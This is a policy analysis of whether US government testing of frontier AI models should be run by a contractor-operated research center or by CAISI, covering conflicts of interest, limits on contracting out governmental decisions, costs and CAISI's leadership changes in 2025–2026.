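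CAISI already has this conflict of interest because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. An FFRDC would be somewhat more independent, since its researchers wouldn't work directly for the officials who promote exports. But Commerce would still approve the center's work and decide whether to renew its contract. The department could reduce the conflict by leaving export promotion out of the center's mission and having CAISI's technical staff, not trade officials, oversee the tests.

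### What the FFRDC form fixes and what it leaves

A federally funded research center avoids two important conflicts of interest if its sponsor enforces the rules. Unlike Accenture, the center doesn't need fees from the developers it tests. It also has little reason to shape a test to win ordinary federal research contracts. Developers don't choose the evaluator or decide what it is paid. These are real advantages over private testing firms, but smaller ones over CAISI, which has no customers either and whose employees must follow stricter rules on personal conflicts of interest.

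A federally funded center does not have to please a paying developer, but it does have to keep the confidence of its sponsoring agency. That agency may also benefit from a good result, because it may be promoting or buying the developer's product.

It also leaves the testers dependent on voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). UK AISI is publicly funded and sells nothing to Anthropic, but it couldn't require the company to submit the model. Any center in that position has a reason to avoid offending developers, even if nobody asks it to soften a report. A legal right to test would be the most reliable remedy. Until Congress provides one, the center could publish which major models it asked to test and whether each developer agreed.

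Commerce could deal with most of the remaining conflicts in the sponsoring agreement by requiring the operator to:

- apply the federal rules on shares and former employers to everyone who designs a test, runs it or approves the report;
- publish its income from AI developers and the interests of its major donors;
- choose the test methods before seeing a model's results, and record any later changes;
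- have a second team, with no ties to the developer, repeat a sample of important tests;
- let staff send a technical disagreement directly to the sponsor and its inspector general;
- state in each public report what the developer or sponsor removed and how this affected the conclusions.

CAISI could adopt nearly all of these without becoming an FFRDC. The second team would cost the most, but the center could use it only for results near a danger threshold, where a small bias could change the decision.

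## What a contractor may decide and what only the government may decide

A federally funded center may do almost all the technical work of testing an AI model, and it may recommend what officials should do about the result. But officials must make the decision themselves, even if the center's staff have no conflicts of interest, because US law reserves "inherently governmental functions" for federal employees. For most steps in testing a model, it is clear whether the center may do them. But a few technical choices, such as which questions go into a benchmark, can largely determine the official decision in advance.

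### The definition and its two tests

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Examples include binding the government to a course of action and applying the law in ways that significantly affect people's life, liberty or property. The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials and advising them, which is most of what an AI evaluator does.

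The main guide to applying this definition is the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's 2011 policy letter to federal agencies, *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. Only the government may perform a function that meets either of the letter's two tests.

The first test is the nature of the function. A contractor can't perform acts that use the country's sovereign power, such as arresting someone or officially representing the United States in an intergovernmental body, even if those acts leave no room for judgment.

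The second test is the exercise of discretion. A function is inherently governmental if the person performing it can commit the government to one course of action over another, unless existing rules both limit the acceptable choices and give officials meaningful oversight. Contractors may still use their judgment in technical matters. The office mentions choosing "what techniques and procedures to employ" and how often to test. An evaluator who gives a model 1,000 attempts at a task instead of ten is using discretion but isn't committing the government to a course of action.

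### Work that contractors may do under close supervision

"Closely associated" functions fall between ordinary contract work and work reserved for the government. An agency must give special consideration to using its own employees for these functions. If it hires a contractor instead, it must supervise the work closely. Examples include drafting policy options, carrying out inspections, and work that gives access to companies' confidential information. Testing unreleased models would usually qualify for the last reason alone.

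FFRDCs may do work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, but the policy letter specifically bars them from performing those functions. Their special relationship with a sponsor therefore gives them more access than other contractors have, but no more power to make decisions reserved for the government.

The agency must specify the range of acceptable decisions in the contract, arrange in advance how officials will review the contractor's choices, and assign enough qualified employees to do the reviews. For work critical to its mission, the agency also needs a way to continue if the contractor fails.

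The government can also supervise a contractor too closely. If officials direct the contractor's staff as they would government employees, the arrangement may become a "personal services" contract, which generally needs specific legal authority. CAISI could approve a center's test plan and inspect its logs, but it should not assign the center's researchers their daily tasks.

About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking the office to reserve closely associated work for federal employees too. If the office had agreed, an FFRDC probably couldn't test unreleased models for the government.

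### What is in force in late 2026

The definition still applies after the overhaul of the purchasing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026) treats both the 1998 definition and the 2011 guidance as current. Officials clarified that the guidance also covers defense agencies in a correction published in Justia's *Management and Budget Office February 13, 2012* (2012).

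In March, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) still banned contracting out inherently governmental functions, and the temporary text in *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban. Before an agency invites bids, it must confirm in writing that the contract includes no such work.

In June 2026 the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposed moving the policy to the part on service contracts, without changing its substance. Contractors would have to identify themselves as contractors when their status might be unclear, and agencies would have to ensure that contractors' documents are marked as contractors' work. The comment period ended on 23 July, but *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, found no date for a final rule.

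Under the same proposal, agencies may not use "advisory and assistance" contracts, which include studies, evaluations and technical services, to get around federal pay limits or hiring procedures. It is unclear how far this rule would apply to an FFRDC that mainly does research. Still, Commerce would be wise to justify a new center mainly by the technical work it needs rather than the salaries it wants to pay.

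The Defense Department has conflicting instructions. In April 2025 its deputy secretary told officials to prioritize privatizing everything that isn't inherently governmental. But the 2011 letter cites a law requiring the department to minimize its use of contractors for work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. FAS's plan to use defense FFRDCs as assessors fits the deputy secretary's instruction better than it fits the law.

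### The steps of testing a model

The table applies these rules to each step. The answers marked "contested" depend on how much freedom the contractor has or on what follows from the result.

| Step | Who may do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks matter | Government, with suggestions from the contractor; contested | This sets agency policy and program priorities |
| Writing the benchmark | Contractor, under close supervision; contested | The work is technical, but the choice of tasks can determine who passes |
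| Running the test | Contractor | Contractors may choose test methods, though confidential data calls for supervision |
| Scoring | Contractor | An approved scoring guide limits discretion |
| Interpreting the result | Contractor, under close supervision; contested | Analysis is allowed, but deciding how much risk to accept is policy |
| Recommending a response | Contractor; contested if officials can't judge the advice | The definition normally excludes recommendations |
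| Setting the danger threshold | Government, using options from the contractor | This is a value judgment about acceptable risk |
| Designating a model | Government; contested if the rule is purely mechanical | This applies government policy to a particular company |
| Delaying a release | Government, if a law allows it | An order to wait affects the developer's property and freedom to publish |
| Imposing a penalty | Government | Deciding cases and collecting fines are reserved functions |
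| Representing the country in talks abroad | Government, with contractors as technical advisers | Foreign relations are governmental by nature |

A center can have some freedom to choose which risks it studies. Contractors may decide which research alternatives to pursue within their assignment, so the center could spend an approved research budget exploring dangers that officials haven't thought of. But officials should decide which of those dangers to include in the regular tests of new models.

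A federal employee should approve a benchmark's final set of tasks and any later changes to that set, because changing the tasks can change which models meet an official threshold. Suppose officials set the threshold at half of 100 tasks, and a model solves 55. If the contractor replaces ten tasks that the model solved with ten that it can't solve, the model scores 45 and falls below the threshold, even though officials haven't changed it.

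A similar division applies to interpreting test results. The center can report that a model failed a test and estimate the chance that it would have passed with better prompting. It shouldn't decide whether a 10% chance that the test missed a hacking ability is low enough to release the model.

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, assigns the decision to designate models to the NSA's director, so a contractor could not make it even if the rule were a simple numerical threshold. A contractor might argue that such a rule leaves no discretion, and that argument is somewhat persuasive under the second test. But scores near the threshold would still require judgment, because repeating the same evaluation might put the model on the other side.

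Whether a contractor's employees may take part in international talks depends on the forum. They can't negotiate with other governments on behalf of the United States. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a nongovernmental body whose American member is a private nonprofit, so a center could help write technical standards there, as FAS wants its proposed laboratory to do, without conducting foreign policy.

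### How cloud security and aircraft certification divide the work

FAS bases its plan for outside assessors on FedRAMP, a cloud-security program in which a federal official makes the final decision. Cloud providers usually pay their assessors, so an FFRDC paid by the government would be more independent.

A FedRAMP official decides whether the government should use a service, and a company that fails can still sell to everyone else. Designating an AI model, however, could delay its release to all customers, so officials need stronger evidence, and the developer needs a way to challenge the decision.

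Aircraft certification gives private employees more power. Congress allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let qualified people outside government inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. At large manufacturers, many of these delegates work for the company whose aircraft they approve.

This system performed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, but key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

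The House Transportation Committee's 2020 inquiry also found problems among the delegates. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing delegates knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported undue pressure.

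The comparison with Boeing fits evaluators hired by AI companies much better than it fits an FFRDC, whose testers would not work for the developer. But an FFRDC would also have to deal with late changes. A developer could retrain a model or give it new tools after the test, just as Boeing expanded MCAS, and officials might rely on a report about a system that no longer exists. The developer should have to disclose such changes, and the center should repeat the affected tests.

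In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that kept the system but tightened it. The FAA must now approve individual delegates, and managers may not interfere with their work. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings on critical systems.

### Officials who sign what the contractor recommends

Critics of outsourcing object that an official without technical expertise will simply sign the contractor's report, so that in practice the contractor makes the decision. The 2011 guidance addresses this risk. A contractor may not do work "so close to a final agency product" that it effectively takes the decision away from officials, and agencies must consider whether a lack of time would prevent proper review. Time is a concern for a 30-day test, because an official who receives the report on day 29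 has little choice but to accept it.

Moving the work inside government doesn't fully solve the problem, because the NSA's director can't personally check every test and must rely on the agency's engineers. Those engineers answer to the director and must follow federal ethics laws, but they could make the same technical mistake as a contractor.

A better reply is that checking a test takes far fewer people than running it. FAS estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 20 to 30 staff-years. If a federal specialist needs three weeks to check one evaluation and rerun part of it, checking 30 would take 90 weeks, or about two staff-years. At the time of the MAX inquiries, the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people for roughly 1,500 delegates, a ratio of one to 33. At that ratio, a 30-person testing team would have less than one overseer.

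Those two specialists would need to be as good as the people they check, so they would be hard to hire on normal federal pay. NIST could sensibly fill the posts using its special authority for highly paid experts. This makes it more plausible that CAISI could supervise a center that does much more testing than CAISI can do itself.

The overseers would also need to keep doing some evaluations themselves. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. CAISI could similarly run every fifth or tenth evaluation itself. It should also record when it rejects or changes the center's recommendations. If it rarely rejects or changes them, the center may simply be doing good work, but an official who can't explain why a recommendation was right probably hasn't reviewed it.

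### The constitutional limit on private power

The Constitution sets a separate limit on giving public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new law under which producers helped to set prices, because a federal commission made the final decision.

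The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to estimate the cost of telephone and internet subsidies, and those estimates determine how much telecommunications companies pay. Opponents argued that the FCC merely approved the company's figures. The Court upheld the system six to three because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions, even though the estimates can take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An AI center that reports to a federal decision-maker should easily meet that standard.

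Private enforcement is less legally secure. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that a private horse-racing authority's powers to investigate and punish people were unconstitutional, while other appeals courts upheld the same law. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration in June 2025. In another case, the appeals court in Washington ruled provisionally in November 2024 that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

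These cases matter more for the standards body that AI companies are planning than for an FFRDC. A voluntary association can generally set rules for its own members. If Congress made membership compulsory and let the association block a model's release, a federal agency would probably need the power to review that decision before it took effect.

A developer would find it harder to rely on the purchasing rules in court. The 2011 letter creates no rights that a company can enforce, so enforcing its limits falls mainly to agencies and the White House budget office. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* adds that even if a court found a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, that would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out.

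### Voluntary and compulsory testing

The contractor does much the same technical work whether the scheme is voluntary or compulsory. The steps around that work differ, because a compulsory scheme uses the government's power instead of relying on the developer's consent.

| Step | Voluntary scheme | Compulsory scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The center can sign an access agreement with the developer | An official demands access under a law |
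| Announcing that the model passed or failed | The center can give its own opinion, if the agreement and its sponsor allow | An official makes the finding, using the center's evidence |
| Delaying the release | The developer agrees to wait | An official orders the delay |
| Responding to a refusal | The center can end its cooperation | An official or court imposes the penalty |

Under S. 2938, the Senate bill that would make testing compulsory, a contractor-run laboratory could test a model, but a federal official would have to decide whether a developer had broken the law and owed a fine. The laboratory's logs might become evidence, and its staff might have to defend their methods in court.

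Participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so neither a contractor nor the NSA's director can use the order to delay a release. In practice, it may not stay voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected standards, and the administration has since reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. If developers believe they can't release a model without a favorable result, the result significantly affects their property, even if the scheme is called voluntary. In that case, a federal official should make each decision, sign it and give the developer the reasons.

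## Funding and direction, compared with an institute inside government

The commerce secretary can have CAISI test a model by telling its director to do so. To get the same test from an FFRDC, the department needs a task order, money to pay for it, and an operator that accepts the terms. These steps take time. They also put some distance between testers and politicians, but CAISI's recent history suggests that this distance would protect a center less than its supporters hope.

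### How work reaches a center

Congress gives money to the sponsoring agency, which spends some of it at the center. Congress often has not passed its annual spending bills when the fiscal year starts on 1 October, so it passes a temporary law that continues the previous year's funding. These laws usually stop agencies from starting new programs, so a testing program planned for October might not begin until the following spring. New money for CAISI can arrive just as late, but its existing staff can start testing a new model without it.

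The sponsor then writes a task order and negotiates the price with the operator. In FAS's plan for testing under Executive Order 14409, the Defense Department would issue a new order for each model. That would be a mistake in a 30-day review. If officials took three weeks to agree on the scope and price, the center would have nine days left for testing. One order covering a year of tests would let officials add each model with a short written instruction, but they would have less control over the details in advance.

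Other agencies can also pay for work at a center, usually under the Economy Act, a law that lets one agency buy services from another. An agency with an urgent question could spend weeks getting the sponsor's permission, documenting that private industry couldn't do the work, and negotiating an agreement, though a standing agreement would shorten the process.

Part of the money goes to overhead, such as buildings, administration and security. The Energy Department normally adds 3% for its own costs when another agency uses its laboratories. If a laboratory also charged 50 cents of overhead for every dollar of direct work, a $1 million order would buy about $647,000 of testing. Government offices have overhead too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that NIST spends about 80 cents on benefits and other operating costs for every dollar of salary.

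A center can do some research without waiting for officials to order it. Energy Department laboratories may spend roughly 6% of their budgets on research that their directors choose. A similar fund at an AI center could pay for early work on a new kind of test. Without one, the center would depend on officials to spot each new danger and order a study.

#### Buying services

A center isn't a federal agency, so it buys computing and outside help under its own purchasing rules. Its sponsor reviews those rules and may have to approve large subcontracts. CAISI has to follow the federal rules, but it can use simplified procedures for most purchases up to $350,000, which would cover the $44,000 agent test in the computing example. The center's advantage is greater when it needs a multimillion-dollar cluster or a long contract with a specialist company.

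CAISI gets much of its outside help without paying for it. NIST's March slides list research and data agreements with METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. More than 290 other organizations take part through a consortium. The agreements give CAISI private test questions and data for very little money. But CAISI can't pay a partner under a cooperative research agreement, so it has little power to insist on a deadline. A center that accepts a task order has to deliver the work, which helps when officials need an answer quickly.

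Other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act or lend it staff. The Institute for Progress considers these stopgaps too small to support even a limited version of CAISI. They could still help in an emergency and would be quicker to arrange than a new center.

A lack of staff could matter more if testing were compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers release them anyway if it missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore let models through untested. A center with a standing task order could take some of the work at busy times.

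### The cap on defense staff-years

Congress caps the amount of technical work the Defense Department may fund at its FFRDCs, currently at 6,053 staff-years. In recent years the annual defense spending law has also barred the department from using its money to create a new FFRDC, which makes FAS's choice of existing centers sensible.

FAS's estimate for AI testing breaks down as follows:

| Work | Staff-years |
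|---|---|
| Running 15 to 30 evaluations | 20–30 |
| Building secure computers and isolated networks | 12–18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6–10 |
| **Total** | **38–58** |

The total is less than 1% of the cap, but it's unclear how much of the cap is free, because the department doesn't publish how many staff-years each center receives. If the centers already use the full allowance, every staff-year spent on AI would come out of other work, such as radar or satellites. The department can move staff-years between projects during the year, so the cap wouldn't legally prevent the AI work, but the department might have to prioritize it over other projects.

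The cap also excludes work funded from the intelligence budgets, so the NSA could probably fund some of the tests without counting them toward the cap. That would make the program easier to start, but it would also make the program's growth harder for Congress to see.

CAISI has no comparable cap, but its budget limits it more severely. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would support about 28 people. The blog stephenvantran (2026), citing Federal News Network, gives a similar figure of roughly 30 staff.

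### What each option would cost

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The first group covers proposals for contractor-run centers, the second covers proposals for a larger CAISI, and the third covers the existing institutes.

| Option | Setup or first year | Each year after setup | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense FFRDCs as assessors | 30–75 | 20–50 | 38–58 staff-years |
| Small National AI Laboratory (TACK) | No estimate | A few tens | Dozens |
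| Full National AI Laboratory | No estimate | About 130, if it matched the Software Engineering Institute | About 700, on the same comparison |
| CAISI+ | 155–275 | 67–155 | 80–150 technical staff |
| "Limited" CAISI | No estimate | 26 | No estimate |
| "Equipped" CAISI | No estimate | 84 | About 185, from the cost assumptions |
| CAISI now | – | 10, or 15 with a loan | About 30 |
| UK AISI now | About 125 in initial funding | About 80 | More than 100 technical staff |

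The table doesn't show whether a contractor is cheaper, because the options cover different work. The defense centers would run classified cyber tests in buildings they already have. The annual cost of CAISI+ includes research and an emergency service for the president, and its setup cost includes a highly secure computing site. The equipped CAISI would also write standards, study China's progress and represent the United States in international standards bodies.

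Congress provided CAISI with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so the Institute for Progress counts $15 million for 2026. The president's 2027 budget requests $27 million for CAISI, including $16 million for faster tests of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones, but would cut NIST, its parent agency, by more than half. An institute can evidently win political support even when its parent agency is out of favor, though Congress still has to provide the money.

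The Institute for Progress states the assumptions behind its $84 million estimate, which makes the estimate useful. It sets contracting at 10% of the cost of staff and overhead (about $7.1 million) and computing at 8% (about $5.7 million). Nearly all the rest pays for people, which supports the earlier conclusion that staff cost an evaluator more than GPUs do. The estimate applies the same rate to everyone, so it probably understates the pay of senior researchers and overstates that of support staff.

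The same paper also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This comparison is less convincing, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with a larger budget. UK AISI's actual spending is a better guide to what a capable institute costs.

Commerce could find some of the money without new legislation. NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress says that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible part. NIST's other laboratories would lose that money, and Congress normally expects notice of large transfers. Still, CAISI's small budget partly reflects Commerce's priorities, and a new FFRDC would have to compete for funds in the same department.

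### The cost of one evaluation

FAS's figures give a rough cost per evaluation for the defense centers. If $20 million a year paid for 15 evaluations and $50 million paid for 30, each would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million. If the annual cost and the number of evaluations varied independently, the range would be $0.7 million to $3.3 million. The first year would cost more because it includes new facilities and hiring. Each evaluation would then cost $2 million to $2.5 million, if the low and high annual costs are again paired with 15 and 30 evaluations.

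CAISI looks cheaper, but that doesn't prove it is more efficient. It had received about $30 million since 2024, according to the same blog, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to HPCwire. That is less than $750,000 each, even if CAISI had spent all its money on testing. However, a quick check of a public Chinese model may count the same as several weeks of testing an unreleased American one. CAISI's budget also excludes the salaries of experts from other agencies who contribute to its tests.

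One more evaluation would cost roughly $400,000 to $600,000, much less than the average. That covers a staff-year at $350,000 and the $44,000 to $250,000 for computing or model use in the earlier example. Much of the rest of the average cost pays for secure systems and support staff that the center needs however many models it tests, so doubling the number of evaluations should less than double the total cost.

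The estimate for the defense centers leaves out several costs:

- the work of the agencies that write the classified benchmarks;
- the federal specialists who check the center's results;
- repeat tests after a developer changes the model;
- the developer's own staff time, and any income it loses by waiting.

Lost income could easily be the largest of these costs. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year in spring 2026, according to stephenvantran. If a new model increased that by only 1%, a week's delay would cost the company about $6 million, more than any of the estimates for the evaluation itself. Paying for extra testers would be worthwhile if it saved even a few days.

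### How quickly officials can change direction

Britain changed UK AISI's remit with a ministerial announcement. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute and said it would focus on security threats, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI. None of this required a new law or a negotiation with a contractor.

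The change did limited damage to the technical work of UK AISI, which continued to test models for dangerous abilities and kept its large research staff. A minister is also entitled to have a public body spend more on fraud and less on bias. But another minister could just as easily drop research on loss of control.

The sponsor of an FFRDC usually has to move more slowly than an agency with its own institute. It can change priorities through new task orders, but it doesn't employ the staff, and a basic change of purpose requires many of the same formal steps as creating a center. Replacing a poor operator can take years. In February 2014, a drum of nuclear waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong material burst at an underground storage site in New Mexico. The Energy Department cut the fee of the lab's operator by about 90% that year, but a new operator didn't take over until November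 2018.

A sponsor that wants to punish a center can act faster by ordering less work. MITRE's canceled contracts in 2025 show how quickly this can happen. So the contract protects a center's staff from direct orders much better than it protects their funding.

### Does distance protect the findings?

Officials may have a stake in a test result, and testers whom they can dismiss have a reason to soften the report. Supporters of placing testers outside government argue that an FFRDC's researchers can be more candid because those officials don't employ them.

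This argument works only if the operator is willing to risk its contract. A university with many other sources of income might be, but a nonprofit that depends on one sponsor has almost as much reason to please that sponsor as a civil servant does. The researchers also need the right to publish what they find.

Opponents point out that the same distance makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Voters can remove the politicians who run a ministry, and a minister has to answer for its mistakes. If an FFRDC wrongly clears a dangerous model, the sponsor can blame the operator, and the operator can say it tested only what the sponsor ordered. A contractor's internal records are also harder for the public to obtain than a ministry's.

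Distance from senior officials can also reduce a tester's influence, because a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it that day. According to ABC News, some people think moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress asked Congress to let CAISI advise senior officials directly.

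#### CAISI's experience in 2025 and 2026

CAISI is a good test of these arguments because the administration changed so much about it in less than two years. The June 2025 reorganization shifted its mission toward national security, competition with China and support for American companies. By March 2026, its official focus areas included helping other countries adopt American AI. According to Axios, Commerce renegotiated CAISI's agreements with developers in May to reflect the secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan.

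Its leadership was even less stable. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but reversed the decision within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who say the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been a vice president at MITRE for nearly four years and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

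Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on 30 June, also became acting head of CAISI. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

Meanwhile, control of CAISI was moving toward the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally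 to a White House office.

An FFRDC would have resisted some of these changes better than others:

| Change at CAISI | Would an FFRDC have been better protected? |
|---|---|
| New mission | Somewhat. Commerce could change priorities through task orders, but not the center's basic purpose so easily. |
| Director replaced within days | Yes. The operator employs the director, though a sponsor may have to approve the choice. |
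| New terms for developers | No, if Commerce held the agreements. |
| Fewer public reports on leading American models | Only if the sponsoring agreement protected the right to publish. |
| Closer White House control | Partly. Officials couldn't reassign the operator's staff, but the White House could still direct the sponsor. |
| Lack of a larger budget | No. |

The director's protection is valuable because an organization with three leaders in four months can hardly plan long-term research. An operator could also have kept its technical managers while Commerce argued with the White House.

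The evidence about CAISI's findings is more mixed. CAISI kept testing models throughout these changes, and there is no public evidence that anyone altered a result. But it has apparently held back mainly its work on leading American models, which is what supporters of distance from government would expect of an office under political control. Security concerns could also explain this.

Congress could protect CAISI without turning it into an FFRDC. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress authorize CAISI by law and protect its current mission from political turnover. This support is notable because the institute is close to the Trump administration. A law could also set a fixed term for the director and require officials to give Congress a reason whenever they block a report.

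Confidential reports to Congress would help with either kind of institution. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of reports of serious AI incidents. Congress could apply a similar rule to test results, so that its oversight committees would see a finding even if the administration withheld it from the public. FAS's plan for CAISI+ includes a National Academies study of the quality of CAISI+'s science, which would help Congress judge the quality of the reports.

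### What audits of research centers have found

FFRDCs have a long record of management problems. According to FAS, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) shares Congress's concerns about oversight, competition and mission creep. Gallo also lists the condition of the centers' buildings and equipment among the main issues for Congress. The Energy Department's management of its contractors has been on GAO's list of high-risk federal activities since 1990.

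#### Mission creep and renewals

Mission creep is easy to imagine at an AI center. An agency might first ask it to test a chatbot, then to choose one, and finally to help build a better one. Each request might be reasonable, but the center would end up judging products that competed with its own work.

The review before each five-year renewal is supposed to catch such problems, but FAS acknowledges concerns about how openly agencies conduct these reviews and how seriously they consider alternatives. Renewing a successful operator's contract without competition, as the Defense Department did at the Software Engineering Institute, makes sense because changing operators disrupts research and may drive away staff. But an operator that expects automatic renewal has less reason to correct its faults. Before each renewal, Commerce could ask outside experts to compare the center's recent work with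 that of CAISI, UK AISI and private evaluators. This would cost much less than a full competition every five years.

#### Too much supervision

Too much supervision has also caused trouble. A commission that Congress set up to study the Energy Department's laboratories concluded in 2015 that the department often told the labs how to do their work when it should have set goals and held them responsible for results. Repeated checks and approvals cost money, took up scientists' time, and removed some of the freedom that is a main reason for using a contractor.

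FAS says the department's move from checking individual transactions to a "systems-based approach" improved oversight but led to new complaints about lost flexibility and micromanagement. Judging a laboratory by its management systems should require fewer approvals, so the complaints suggest that officials found it hard to give up control. Officials would be even more tempted to intervene in AI testing, because a single result could become front-page news.

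In its plan for defense assessors, FAS argues that these are problems of governance and cost that do not significantly reduce the centers' technical ability. That is partly right, since Los Alamos can have a badly managed contract and still employ excellent physicists. But good researchers may leave if they spend too much time seeking approval, and a center that drifts from its mission may be unprepared when its sponsor needs it. If contracting delays push an evaluation past the model's release, that is also a technical failure.

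Institutes inside government have similar problems. The secretary ordered a change to CAISI's mission, and politicians can micromanage a government office more easily than a contractor. The audits therefore support careful supervision more than they support choosing one form over the other.

### The experts a sponsor needs

A sponsor can avoid both neglect and micromanagement only if its own staff understand the work. Experts told the Institute for Defense Analyses that good technical expertise and trust between laboratory leaders and their sponsors are important to a center's success. NASA, for example, employs many engineers who can judge mission proposals from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA sets the broad goals, and the laboratory can propose missions that serve them. After the National Academies recommended a mission to return samples from Mars in 2011, NASA decided to send another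 rover and assigned the laboratory to build and operate Perseverance.

An AI sponsor would need people who could do the same for model testing. Checking 30 evaluations a year would take about two staff-years on the earlier estimate. If the sponsor also ran every tenth evaluation itself, it would need about three more. It would also need perhaps seven people to decide what to test, write task orders, deal with developers and explain the results to senior officials. Those 12 people would cost about $4.2 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, or 8% to 21% of the annual cost of FAS's defense assessors.

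CAISI could probably supply that team now, but doing so would take 12 of its roughly 30 staff. The rest would have to handle standards, research, Chinese models and everything else Commerce expects of CAISI. A new center would therefore require a stronger CAISI, at least at first, even if the center took over most of the testing.

The sponsor's experts would have to keep testing models themselves, or they would soon lose the ability to judge the center's work. An office that tests models, advises ministers or the president, and holds the agreements with developers is already a small AI institute. If Commerce closed CAISI to pay for an FFRDC, it would have to build another such office to direct the center.
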